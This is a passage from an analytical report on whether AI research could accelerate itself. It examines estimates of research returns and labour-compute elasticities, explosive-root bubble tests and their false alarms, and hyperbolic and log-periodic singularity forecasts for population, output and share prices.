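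Their baseline specification treats the input as raw computing power. It gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for doubts about the data. On this estimate, plentiful AI labour could make up for a fixed stock of chips, and the main remaining question would be whether *r* exceeds 1.

The alternative specification treats the input as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each experiment needs more computing power as those models grow, so Whitfill and Wu add training computing power to the regression. The elasticity becomes −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and Whitfill and Wu would consider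 a software explosion implausible.

Both answers come from computing power's growing share of spending. In the baseline specification, the price of computing power was falling, so its share could rise only if companies bought disproportionately more of it, as they would if it were a substitute for labor. In the alternative, the price of a frontier-sized experiment was rising faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share on computing power, presumably because they couldn't easily replace it with labor.

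Which price matters depends on whether researchers can learn what they need to know about large models from small experiments. The data can't show this, because the panel includes headcounts, wages, chip prices and the computing power used for training, but not what companies learn from experiments of different sizes.

Whitfill and Wu also had no data series for research computing power. They set it at one third of training computing power for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption, so the alternative specification has no observed variation in the input it focuses on. For the same year, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. A different fixed ratio would leave both elasticities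 unchanged, but a ratio that shifted over the decade could make both wrong.

Headcounts are rough too, since they include sales and operations staff. Many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

| Data used | Raw computing power | Frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Full panel | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
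| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the different price calculation lowers the baseline elasticity from well above 1 to slightly below it, which would make the inputs complements. The practical effect would be small, since an elasticity of 0.89 still allows a speed-up of more than 300 times if the two inputs have equal weights.

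One argument for preferring the alternative specification is that adding training computing power changed the baseline estimate by a very large amount, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct. But most of these series rose or fell together for a decade, so in a regression on 27 observations, the coefficient on one series can easily reflect the effect of another.

Forethought's model assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which is a useful middle case. At that value, a 1% increase in labour raises total research effort by 1% times labour's share of spending. If that share is one third, the three central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6 for labour alone, provided the author counts they are based on represent total research effort. All three are also below 1 if the share is one half. Forethought gets back above 1 only by including capability gains and improvements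 made after the main training run.

### Problems with the measurements

Research inputs and outputs usually grow together, which makes their relationship hard to estimate. In the US productivity data, the two series have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, at this correlation, 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β. The data can still identify the ratio of λ to β, but only if research input affects productivity. A test of that assumption gave a p-value of 0.13, which does not rule out the possibility that research input has no effect. Researchers cannot run this test for most AI fields because they have only a single growth rate for each.

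Epoch AI notes that hardware has also improved about as rapidly as software, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms. An estimate that leaves out hardware counts hardware's contribution as the researchers'.

Counts of people also leave out ideas from outside the group counted. Language models use methods that researchers in other fields invented, and company headcounts exclude academics. The direction of the error depends on whether the counted or the uncounted group grew faster. Suppose software efficiency triples each year. Then *r* is 1.6 if the analyst counts only a new specialty whose number of authors doubles every year, but 2.7 if the analyst counts a broader field that grows by 50% a year.

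AI labour is becoming a research input, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on it. They assume this spending is still small when they calculate an *r* of 1. If AI labour averaged 5% of research spending over the six months when its share of OpenAI's research computing grew 100-fold, the same ratio would give an *r* of about 0.7.

The pace of software progress is at least as uncertain. In a newsletter post, a researcher at Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If research effort triples each year, these figures imply an *r* of 2.1, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.6. Uncertainty about the pace of software progress alone therefore produces almost all of Forethought's range.

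The post also questions whether this progress comes mainly from new algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency, yet their designs are not very different. Better training data could explain part of the gap. In *distillation*, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. In an early case, the small model kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took about 3% as much computing power to train. Such gains require someone to train the larger model first.

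Scale could explain much of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments the post describes, compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design for language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 calculations gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that comes from the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

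A company that adopted both changes and then kept buying chips would show rapid software progress for years without making another discovery, and its estimated *r* would be too high. However, the largest of these experiments used only about 10^18 calculations, so the extrapolation covers a factor of 100,000. The post's author concludes that a software explosion is less likely than usually estimated, but still possible.

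### Harder ideas in chips and other industries

The best-known evidence on research returns is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), in which Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that research effort had risen while research productivity had fallen in a range of industries, products and firms. Their figures imply an *r* of about 0.32 for the US economy. Erdil and colleagues got a similar 0.25 from the same data, but they doubt both numbers because the link between research input and productivity is weak. They also cite earlier critics who argued that the results for chips in particular depend on how research input is measured.

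Even in chips, *r* can be above 1 while ideas get harder to find. If chip efficiency doubles every two years while research effort doubles every ten, each doubling of efficiency takes about 15% more effort than the last, so ideas are getting harder to find. But efficiency doubles five times for each doubling of effort, so *r* is 5.

*r* is also a poor guide to acceleration in an industry whose products don't do its research. SAT solvers have the highest estimate in the table, but their efficiency took about two years to double on average, because people were still doing the research. The history of other industries is therefore not a clean test of whether an *r* above 1 produces an explosion.

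Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automation, even as each step gets harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives the examples of writing, printing and digital networks, which let more people work in parallel and build on one another's results.

In a limited test of prediction, Erdil and colleagues fitted two models to the first 80% of the Stockfish data, one in which testing affects progress and one in which it doesn't. The remaining 20% was about 16 times as probable under the first model as under the second. This modestly supports the idea production function, but they chose the cut-off so that the fitting period included a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks. A model fitted only to earlier data would have had little basis for predicting a jump of that size.

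Applying the equation to an automated AI company would mean extrapolating much further from the data behind it. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion would be far faster.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Experiments could separate the effects of labour and computing power, which have always grown together. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour.

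The cheapest option is to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. If they expected little from either increase alone but a lot from the two together, that would suggest that researchers and computing power are strong complements. The answers would be opinions, although about a choice that managers face regularly.

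Whitfill and Wu plan to measure the elasticity in randomised trials and to estimate λ and β separately. The Epoch AI post calls for testing individual algorithms in much larger training runs, which could show how much the gains depend on scale. It also suggests observing how software progress changes when researchers are short of computing power. Few organisations outside the leading companies could afford the largest of these tests.

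Companies could supply some of the missing evidence by disclosing data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the computing power used to train models since 2024, and how research spending divides among staff, experiments and running AI models. Those figures would improve the estimates of both growth rates in the ratio. The shortcut would still rely on growth being steady, which would not be true during self-sustaining acceleration.

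## Tests for explosive growth and their false alarms in financial markets

Estimating *r* requires data on research inputs, which companies mostly keep private. Another approach uses only output data. If feedback sustains itself, capability should grow faster the higher it gets, and an analyst can test a series for that pattern. Economists developed such tests to find bubbles in asset prices. Unlike log-periodic and hyperbolic curve fits, these tests don't predict when the growth will end.

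In the standard model, a bubble is the part of a share's price that expected dividends do not justify. Investors pay it because they expect to sell at a higher price later. They will hold the share only if the bubble grows, on average, at the rate of return they require. As the bubble grows, it therefore adds more to the price each year, and the price becomes explosive even if dividends are not.

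### The regression

The tests all use one regression:

change in *y* = α + β × (previous level of *y*) + random shock

Here *y* is the series, α is a constant, and β measures how the change depends on the level. If β is below 0, the series tends to return to an average. If β is 0, the series has a *unit root*, and each shock moves it permanently, as in a random walk. If β is above 0, the series has an *explosive root*, and its expected change increases with its level. For example, if α is 0 and β is 0.03, the expected monthly rise is 3 when the series is at 100 and 6 when it is at 200.

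The null hypothesis is that β is 0, and the alternative is that β is positive. The test statistic, called the augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) statistic, is the estimate of β divided by its standard error. "Augmented" means that the regression can also include recent changes in the series, known as lags. Economists more often use this statistic to test for a negative β.

A single regression on a long series can easily miss a bubble that burst, because the crash looks like a return to the average and pulls down the estimate of β.

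### SADF, GSADF and BSADF

In 2011, Phillips, Wu and Yu dealt with this problem by repeating the regression on a growing part of the series, called the window. The smallest window is usually a fraction 0.01 + 1.8/√*T* of the sample, where *T* is the number of observations. With 100 monthly observations, that is 19 months. The analyst calculates the ADF statistic for months 1 to 19, then 1 to 20, and so on up to 1 to 100. The largest of these 82 values is the supremum ADF statistic, or SADF.

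All the SADF windows start in the first month, so a crash early in the series still affects every later window. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2013), a draft of a paper published in 2015, varies the starting month too. The same 100 observations then give 3,403 windows, and the largest ADF statistic among them is the generalised SADF, or GSADF. The maximum over more windows tends to be higher, so the GSADF needs a higher threshold. With 400 observations and a smallest window of 40, the 5% threshold is 1.50 for the SADF and 2.21 for the GSADF.

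The SADF result can depend on where the sample starts. In one simulation by Phillips and his co-authors, a price series of 400 observations had several bubbles that collapsed. The SADF for the full series was 0.71, too low to reject the null even at the 10% level. When they dropped the first 200 observations, it rose to 1.39, enough to reject at the 5% level. The GSADF for the full series was 8.59, more than three times its 1% threshold.

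To date a bubble, the analyst fixes the end of the window at a particular month and takes the largest ADF statistic over all possible starts. This maximum is the backward SADF, or BSADF. A bubble begins in the first month the BSADF rises above its threshold and ends when it falls back below. Analysts usually also require a minimum duration. The BSADF for a given month uses no later data, so a central bank could in principle calculate it every month as a warning.

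### Results for the Nasdaq and the S&P 500

Phillips, Wu and Yu applied the SADF to the Nasdaq share index from 1973 to 2005 and found explosive prices from mid-1995. The explosive period began about 16 months before Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, asked in December 1996 how one could know when "irrational exuberance" had inflated asset values.

For the S&P 500, Phillips and colleagues used 1,680 monthly values of the ratio of prices to dividends, from 1871 to 2010. Dividing by dividends keeps explosive growth in dividends from being mistaken for a bubble. The GSADF was 4.21, above its 1% threshold of 3.31. The BSADF marked the boom of the mid-1950s, the dot-com bubble from July 1995 to August 2001, and the months before the crashes of 1929 and 1987. It also marked several shorter episodes, including the panic of 1907. The older dating method, which keeps the start of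 the window fixed, detected only the dot-com bubble and a recovery in 1879–80.

Matching well-known events is weaker evidence than it seems, because a method that marks many periods in 140 years of share prices will match some events by chance. The BSADF test also marked October 2008 to April 2009, which includes the worst of a crash. It can't distinguish a bubble from a collapse, because an accelerating fall also gives a positive β.

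### False alarms

The tests assume that shocks are independent, that their typical size doesn't change permanently, and that the series has almost no *drift*, meaning steady average growth. When these assumptions hold, the false alarm rate is close to the intended 5%, but financial data often violate all three.

Changing volatility can cause the most false alarms. In *Tests for Explosive Financial Bubbles in the Presence of Non-stationary Volatility*, Harvey, Leybourne and colleagues (2014) simulated random walks in which the standard deviation of the shocks changed partway through. When it rose sixfold, the SADF raised a false alarm in about 70% of cases. When the same rise was gradual, the rate was still more than 40%. Falling volatility slightly reduced the false alarm rate. A sixfold rise is extreme, though. They cite stock market studies in which the variance differed between periods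 by a factor of about ten, so the standard deviation differed by a factor of a little over three.

In stock markets, volatility also tends to increase more after bad news than after good news, which economists call the leverage effect. Monschang and Wilfling (2019), in *Sup-ADF-style bubble-detection methods under test*, estimated this effect from Nasdaq data for the fairly calm years 1988 to 1994 and included it in simulated random walks.

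Serial correlation means that a shock in one month partly carries over into the next, so a run of positive shocks can look like explosive growth over a short window. Pedersen and Schütte (2017), in *Testing for Explosive Bubbles in the Presence of Autocorrelated Innovations*, simulated several degrees of serial correlation, based on US share prices and on house prices in 17 countries.

Drift causes false alarms. In a random walk without drift, the estimate of β tends to fall below its true value of 0, so the usual thresholds are low. Strong drift removes most of this bias, so the statistic crosses those thresholds too often. Caravello, Psaradakis and Sola (2023), in *Rational Bubbles*, simulated share prices with drift of 0.1% a month and monthly shocks of 1%, which are realistic values for US shares.

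The table shows how often each test raised a false alarm, as a percentage of simulated series with no explosive root. The intended rate is 5% throughout.

| Simulated data | SADF, 100 observations | GSADF, 100 observations | SADF, 1,600 observations | GSADF, 1,600 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leverage effect | 22 | 15 | 6 | 29 |
| 30% of each shock repeats in the next month, no lags | 16 | 20 | 22 | 36 |
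| 80% of each month's shock carries over, no lags | 76 | 97 | 94 | 100 |
| 80% of each month's shock carries over, one lag | 17 | 47 | 8 | 26 |
| Drift of 0.1% a month | 7 | 9 | 32 | 35 |

More data often makes false alarms more likely. With 1,600 observations, the GSADF test checks over a million windows, any of which might look explosive, and drift has more time to dominate the random shocks.

Adding lags, the textbook remedy for serial correlation, can itself cause false alarms in these tests. Pedersen and Schütte found that with independent shocks and 100 observations, the GSADF test with six unnecessary lags raised a false alarm 74% of the time. When a standard statistical criterion chose the number of lags, up to six, the rate was still 65%. Many of the test's windows are short, and a regression that estimates eight coefficients from about 20 observations is unreliable.

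The S&P 500 result is open to the same criticism. Pedersen and Schütte estimate that 28% of each shock to the price–dividend ratio repeats in the next month, and Phillips and colleagues used no lags in their main test. In the simulation closest to these conditions, the false alarm rate is 36%. However, Phillips and colleagues also ran the GSADF with three lags and a matching threshold, and the test still rejected the null at the 5% level.

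### Repeated dating

The GSADF's 5% false-alarm rate covers a whole series, while the BSADF's covers a single month, so false alarms accumulate when an analyst checks the BSADF every month. Caravello and colleagues measured this accumulation on random walks with negligible drift, so no other problem in the data contributed to it.

| Observations | Series with at least one false episode | Series with a false episode of 12 months or more | Average number of false episodes |
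|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 4% | 1.5 |
| 200 | 84% | 11% | 2.6 |
| 400 | 92% | 26% | 4.2 |
| 800 | 97% | 45% | 6.9 |
| 1,600 | 99% | 69% | 11.1 |

A minimum duration of a year works well in short series but poorly in long ones. Running the GSADF first, and dating episodes only if it rejects the null, brings the overall false-alarm rate back to about 5%. But if the GSADF gives a false alarm, the BSADF will usually supply dates for it, which may make the alarm more convincing.

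The dates also depend on the data frequency. Using Nasdaq data from 1973 to 2017, Monschang and Wilfling found four bubbles in monthly data and three in daily data, even though they required a bubble to last six months in both. In the daily data, the 2008–09 episode was absent and the dot-com bubble ended five months earlier.

### Repairs and their cost

Most repairs replace the standard thresholds with ones computed for the series being tested, using a method called a *bootstrap*. The analyst generates many artificial series that have the same troublesome features as the real one but no explosive root, then sets the threshold at the value that the test statistic exceeds in only 5% of them.

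Harvey and colleagues correct for changing volatility with a *wild bootstrap*. They multiply each observed change by a random number with an average of 0 and add up the results to form an artificial series. This series keeps the turbulent periods of the original but randomizes the direction of each change. In samples of 200, the correction brought the false alarm rate down to slightly above 5% even when volatility rose sharply. The corrected test detected real bubbles about as often as the original test would have with correct thresholds. Both detected fewer bubbles when volatility rose, so part of the uncorrected test's apparent power in such data came from its false alarms.

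Pedersen and Schütte handle serial correlation with a *sieve bootstrap*, which estimates how shocks carry over from one period to the next and builds the same pattern into the artificial series. False alarm rates fell to between 3% and 8%. With independent shocks, the bootstrap lowered the GSADF's detection rate from 75% to 70% at 100 observations, but barely lowered it at 200 or more.

Drift is harder to correct for. Caravello and colleagues use a wild bootstrap that keeps the series' average growth. Used alone, this bootstrap overcorrects, so the GSADF raised false alarms in only about 1% of series with 100 observations and 3% of those with 1,600. A test with so few false alarms will probably miss more real bubbles. They then calibrated the bootstrap with a second one inside it, which raised the rates to 3% and 7% but required 500,000 additional artificial series for each series tested.

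Harvey's method removes drift from the artificial series, and the sieve bootstrap removes both drift and changes in volatility. Caravello's version can keep all three features, but the main simulations of it used only data with independent shocks and constant volatility.

Some well-known bubbles look doubtful after these corrections. Pedersen and Schütte tested the ratio of house prices to rents in 17 rich countries. The GSADF with automatic lags found a bubble in every country at the 1% level. With the sieve bootstrap, it found bubbles in five countries at that level and in nine at the 5% level. The bubbles it no longer detected included those in Germany and Italy, where a chart of the data shows no obvious bubble.

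Caravello and his co-authors retested the S&P 500 from 1927 to 2020. For the logarithm of prices, the GSADF statistic was 2.99, above the usual 1% threshold of 2.87. Their bootstrap put the 5% threshold at 3.51, so the evidence for a bubble was no longer significant even at the 5% level. For the price–dividend ratio, the test still rejected the null at the 10% level but not at 5%. After they also corrected for repeated dating, no episode in either series, including the dot-com boom, lasted longer than five months.

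There may still have been a dot-com bubble, because the tests can also miss real ones. In simulated series with 100 observations, the GSADF detected 75% of bubbles that grew by about 6% a month for 15 months. But Monschang and Wilfling used values estimated from the Nasdaq to simulate a less regular kind of bubble, which can deflate gradually and start growing again. The GSADF detected it in 4% of series with 100 observations, 11% with 200 and 58% with 400. At 100 observations, the test was no more likely to raise an alarm with a bubble than without one.

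### Applying the tests to AI capability

Running these tests on raw measures of AI progress would almost certainly indicate explosive growth. If software efficiency doubles every six months, it grows by about 12% a month, and a regression on its level gives a β of 0.12, even though ordinary exponential growth needs no feedback. The test therefore has to use the logarithm of the series, in which constant percentage growth becomes a straight line and β is 0. Time horizons must be converted to logarithms, but the Epoch Capabilities Index is already logarithmic under Cunningham and colleagues' definition of capability.

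On a logarithmic scale, a positive β means the percentage growth rate rises with the level. If β stays constant, growth follows Ord's example of a super-exponential curve that never reaches infinity. Hyperbolic growth also gives a positive β, so the test cannot distinguish between the two.

In a series of only 40 models or months, the smallest window has about 12 observations. The GSADF test then runs regressions on 435 windows, and the shortest ones estimate two coefficients from 11 changes. The simulations above start at 100 observations, and even at that length detection is unreliable for some kinds of bubble and extra lags cause many false alarms.

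**Strong drift.** US share prices rose by about 0.25% a month in Caravello's data. If software efficiency doubles every six months, its logarithm rises by about 0.12 a month, almost 50 times as much. The test's behaviour depends on the ratio of drift to the size of the shocks, which is probably much higher for AI than for shares. In a series of 100 observations, the GSADF's 5% threshold is about 2.0 if drift is negligible and 3.9 if it dominates. Caravello and colleagues found that the higher threshold is too strict for shares but works well when drift is much stronger, so it is likely to suit AI series better.

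**Record-setting models.** Charts of frontier capability usually show only models that beat all earlier ones, so the series never falls. It stays flat between records and then jumps, which violates the assumption of independent shocks of similar size. If the jumps grow over time, the effect resembles rising volatility.

Drawing a straight line between records to get monthly values adds another problem, because it produces runs of identical changes. Caravello and his co-authors found the clearest explosive episodes in their US stock market data in dividends, which theory gives little reason to expect to explode. They suspect these episodes appear because the monthly dividend figures were filled in by drawing straight lines between quarterly ones.

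Using one observation per model avoids the straight lines but can hide a real acceleration. If companies release models twice as often and each model improves on the last by as much as before, progress per month doubles while progress per model stays the same.

Even with perfect thresholds, the test would not distinguish feedback from a single speed-up. Suppose that, without any feedback, the logarithm of capability rises by 0.1 a month for 20 months and by 0.2 a month for the next 20, with random monthly variation of 0.05. Capability is higher in the faster months, so the regression gives a positive β. The ADF statistic for the whole period would be about 4.7, and the GSADF would be at least as high. That exceeds even the threshold for series with strong drift. An alarm on Epoch AI's index could therefore reflect only its change of pace in April 2024.

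The test would also be slow to detect real feedback. In the earlier example, *r* is 1.2 and software efficiency first doubles in six months. After two years, efficiency would be about 31 times its starting level, and the monthly rise in its logarithm would have gone from 0.11 to 0.19. By a rough calculation, the ADF statistic for the whole period would reach 3.9 only if random variation in the monthly rise had a standard deviation below about 0.03. After three years, a standard deviation of about 0.08 would be low enough, but by then efficiency would have risen almost 600-fold. A series of records is likely to vary more than this, since it shows no growth in months without a new record.

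A more reliable version of the test would take its thresholds from simulated AI progress. The analyst would generate many histories in which underlying capability grows at a constant rate, apply the actual release dates, keep only the models that set a record, and fill the gaps as in the real data. Running the full procedure on these histories, including the monthly checks, would show how often it raises a false alarm. A second set of histories, with one change of pace but no feedback, would show how often the test mistakes a change of pace for feedback. The analyst would also need to fix the number of lags and the smallest window before looking at the real series.

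### AI share prices

Share prices suit these tests better because they provide thousands of daily observations. But an explosive root in AI companies' share prices would not be evidence about AI research. Phillips and colleagues note that a change in the rate investors use to discount future income can make prices temporarily explosive without a bubble. Investors might also bid up prices because they expect higher profits from selling chips or subscriptions, whether or not AI is speeding up its own development.

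The absence of an explosive root would be just as uninformative. If investors suddenly became convinced that AI research was about to accelerate, prices would jump at once to reflect the expected profits. Prices would then grow at roughly the normal rate of return, so the tests might detect nothing unusual even while research was accelerating.

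## Curves that reach infinity at a date, and how their forecasts have fared

Unlike tests for explosive roots, a hyperbolic curve gives a date when growth would become infinite. Since 1960, researchers have fitted such curves to population, economic output, share prices and computing. The best-known of the resulting dates passed in November 2026.

### Why the date is so sensitive

The simplest hyperbola is *N* = *C*/(*t*₀ − *t*), where *N* is the quantity at time *t*, *C* is a constant and *t*₀ is the *critical date*, when *N* would become infinite. The reciprocal, 1/*N*, falls in a straight line and reaches zero at *t*₀. An analyst can therefore estimate *t*₀ by plotting the reciprocals, fitting a straight line to them and extending it to zero. Published fits usually also raise (*t*₀ − *t*) to a power and use a computer to find the best-fitting values.

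For example, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the years in which world population reached each billion up to six. United Nations estimates put the seventh in 2011 and the eighth in 2022. Two points define a straight line, so each pair of neighbouring years gives its own critical date.

| Population growth | Period | Years taken | Critical date |
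|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion | 1804–1927 | 123 | 2050 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 1927–1960 | 33 | 2026 |
| 3 to 4 billion | 1960–1974 | 14 | 2016 |
| 4 to 5 billion | 1974–1987 | 13 | 2039 |
| 5 to 6 billion | 1987–1999 | 12 | 2059 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 1999–2011 | 12 | 2083 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 2011–2022 | 11 | 2099 |

A small change in the last observation can move the date by several years. If the world's population had reached eight billion one year later, the final critical date would have been 2107 instead of 2099.

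Older data help little in estimating when a curve will reach infinity. In the year 1000, a critical date of 2026 was 1,026 years away and one of 2046 was 1,046 years away, a difference of 2%. Errors in medieval population estimates are much larger than that. In 1960 the distances were 66 and 86 years, a difference of 30%. The estimated date therefore depends mostly on the latest observations, which a temporary boom or slump can easily distort.

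### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most species, but that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might develop technology that lets it grow even faster.

Their best fit put the critical date late in 2026, give or take 5.5 years, and typically missed the data by about 7%. They named Friday 13 November, which Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes as a joke. They also calculated that Napoleon could have used the same equation to predict the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

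The date passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Yet the forecast looked good for decades. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, 26 years after growth peaked. It fell behind only around 2000.

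Tracking the growth rate would have revealed the departure from the fitted curve earlier than tracking the population level. The curve's annual growth rate is roughly 1 divided by the number of years left before it reaches infinity, so growth should have averaged about 2.1% between 1974 and 1987 and 3% between 1987 and 1999. The actual averages were 1.7% and 1.5%. Population stayed ahead of the curve for so long because it had grown faster than the curve in the 1960s.

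The fit failed because technology kept improving but no longer sped up population growth. In most of the world, people used the gains to live better and had fewer children. The 5.5-year margin covered only errors in fitting the equation, not the chance that the equation would stop applying.

The close fit to the distant past was also less impressive than it looked. The equation implies about 95 million people at the time of Christ, while Johansen and Sornette put the figure at roughly 300 million. *End of the world in 2026?* gives an example of another curve that fits the data reasonably well, with a critical date near 2100 and a slightly higher exponent.

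Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700. The fitted hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030, close to the date in the 1960 result, but the hyperbolic growth it extrapolates has already ended.

### Johansen and Sornette's forecast for the Dow

Johansen and Sornette fitted similar curves to world population, world output and six share indices, and concluded that all had grown faster than exponentially. Simple fits gave critical dates of 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones index and 2067 for the S&P 500. They then added *log-periodic* oscillations, cycles that get shorter as the critical date approaches. This moved the best fit to 2056 for population and 2053 for the Dow, although a second solution for population gave 2079. Their overall estimate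 was 2052, give or take ten years.

That margin came from refitting the population curve to eight versions of the data, most of them with a few early or late observations removed. Seven versions gave similar results, but the one that ended in 1970, when population growth was at its peak, gave a clearly different result. The estimate therefore depended on data from the slowdown.

The fit to the Dow involved more judgement. Many combinations of settings matched 210 years of prices almost equally well, and Johansen and Sornette discarded most of them because some of the settings had values that seemed implausible. The best remaining curve had the Dow reaching 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. They warned that extrapolating growth so close to the critical date was unreliable.

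The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. On 1 December 2026 it closed at 50,935, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). That was about half the forecast. The Dow had risen by an average of 5.9% a year since early 2000. In the forecast, it rose by about 15% a year between 2019 and 2026.

### Roodman's forecast of explosive output

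Roodman fitted a model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model lets growth vary at random around a rate that depends on the size of the economy, which allows for events such as plagues, wars and inventions that a smooth curve leaves out. In simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 1527.

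In simulations that start from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69, but odds this extreme are possible only because the calculation assumes that the form of the equation is correct. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gives 2047 as the median and contrasts it with the conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

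The ancient data are weak. The output figure for 10,000 BCE is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard value for bare subsistence. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so output grew mostly through population growth. Most of this series is therefore close to the population series behind the 1960 forecast.

Recent growth is also slower than the model predicts. Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and then predicting the next value. If the model were right, the actual values would be spread evenly across the percentiles of its predictions. Instead, it underestimated growth during industrialisation, with output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 above the 90th percentile, and has overestimated growth since 1990, with all four values low.

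As with population, the error is clearer in the growth rate than in the level of output. The smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 passes close to actual output in 2019, but by then it is rising by more than 6% a year. Actual output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period. Starting from that rate would delay infinity by about two decades, according to a rough calculation that ignores random shocks.

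Other work puts the change earlier. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) plots the reciprocals of world output and finds a straight line from the year 1000 to about 1955. After that, growth becomes slower and roughly exponential. *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* (2015) estimates that the growth rate fell from about 3.2% in 1980 to 2.7% in 2014.

Researchers also dispute whether a single curve can describe the whole of economic history. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the claim that the growth rate rose with the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. The alternative is a few separate accelerations, each with its own cause. In a comment on Garfinkel's piece, Roodman replies that the growth rate need not rise in full proportion to output for the curve to reach infinity. Roodman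 estimates that doubling output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46, and any factor above 1 is enough. But that reply doesn't settle whether the past was one smooth acceleration. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which favours the accelerating pattern, calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains how growth could have accelerated for millennia and then stopped accelerating. If ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires an ever larger population. When more output leads to more people, growth can accelerate. That feedback ended once families stopped having more children as they got richer. On this account, for growth to accelerate again, there would need to be a new link between output and the number of researchers, which AI might provide.

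### Log-periodic predictions of crashes

Financial researchers use a similar curve to look for bubbles. The *log-periodic power law singularity* model, or LPPLS, describes the logarithm of a price *P*:

ln *P* = *A* + *B* × (*t*₀ − *t*)^β × [1 + *D* × cos(ω × ln(*t*₀ − *t*) + φ)]

*A* is the logarithm of the price at the critical date. *B* is negative in a bubble, and β is between 0 and 1, so the price stays finite but its growth rate becomes infinite. The cosine adds oscillations of size *D*. Their frequency, ω, determines how quickly the cycles shorten, and φ shifts them in time. With an ω of 6.3, each cycle is about 37% as long as the one before. The model's developers attribute the acceleration to traders imitating one another, and expect a crash or other change of regime around the critical date.

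Johansen and Sornette list matches with the crashes of 1929 and 1987, the Nasdaq fall of 2000 and many others. Matching known events is weak evidence, as with the BSADF's dates. Grobys (2025), in *Log-periodicity*, cites a study of 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven had values within the limits that the model's developers had proposed after seeing earlier results.

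The date of the 1987 crash is hard to recover from earlier prices, even in hindsight. Three analyses of the same S&P 500 prices, from 1980 to the end of 1986, put the critical date 109, 158 and 294 trading days after the data ended. The crash came after 202 trading days.

Grobys shows why the estimates differ so much. He fitted the model to monthly S&P 500 prices from 1871 to 2022, running the computer search from 500 random starting points. About half of the searches succeeded, and they gave critical dates from 2025 to 2174. Yet the best fit's error was only 0.1% smaller than the typical fit's.

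Grobys also examined a common test of whether the pattern is real. Analysts fit the curve, subtract it from the data and report an LPPLS signature if the remainder keeps returning to an average. To measure false alarms, he drew monthly or daily returns at random from the real data and joined them into 1,000 artificial price series for each dataset. These series had the same kinds of gains and losses as the originals but no log-periodic pattern.

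| Data behind the artificial series | False alarms, intended rate 1% | False alarms, intended rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, monthly, 1871–2022 | 84.8% | 96.9% |
| S&P 500, daily, 1980–1986 | 82.8% | 95.9% |
| Gold futures, daily, 2015–2024 | 81.0% | 94.7% |

The alarms arise because the usual thresholds are meant for raw data. A curve with seven adjustable values can follow many of the slow movements of a random walk, and what is left after the fit then returns to its average even when the series has no pattern. A right-tailed unit-root test with an intended false-alarm rate of 1% raised false alarms 13% of the time on the artificial monthly series.

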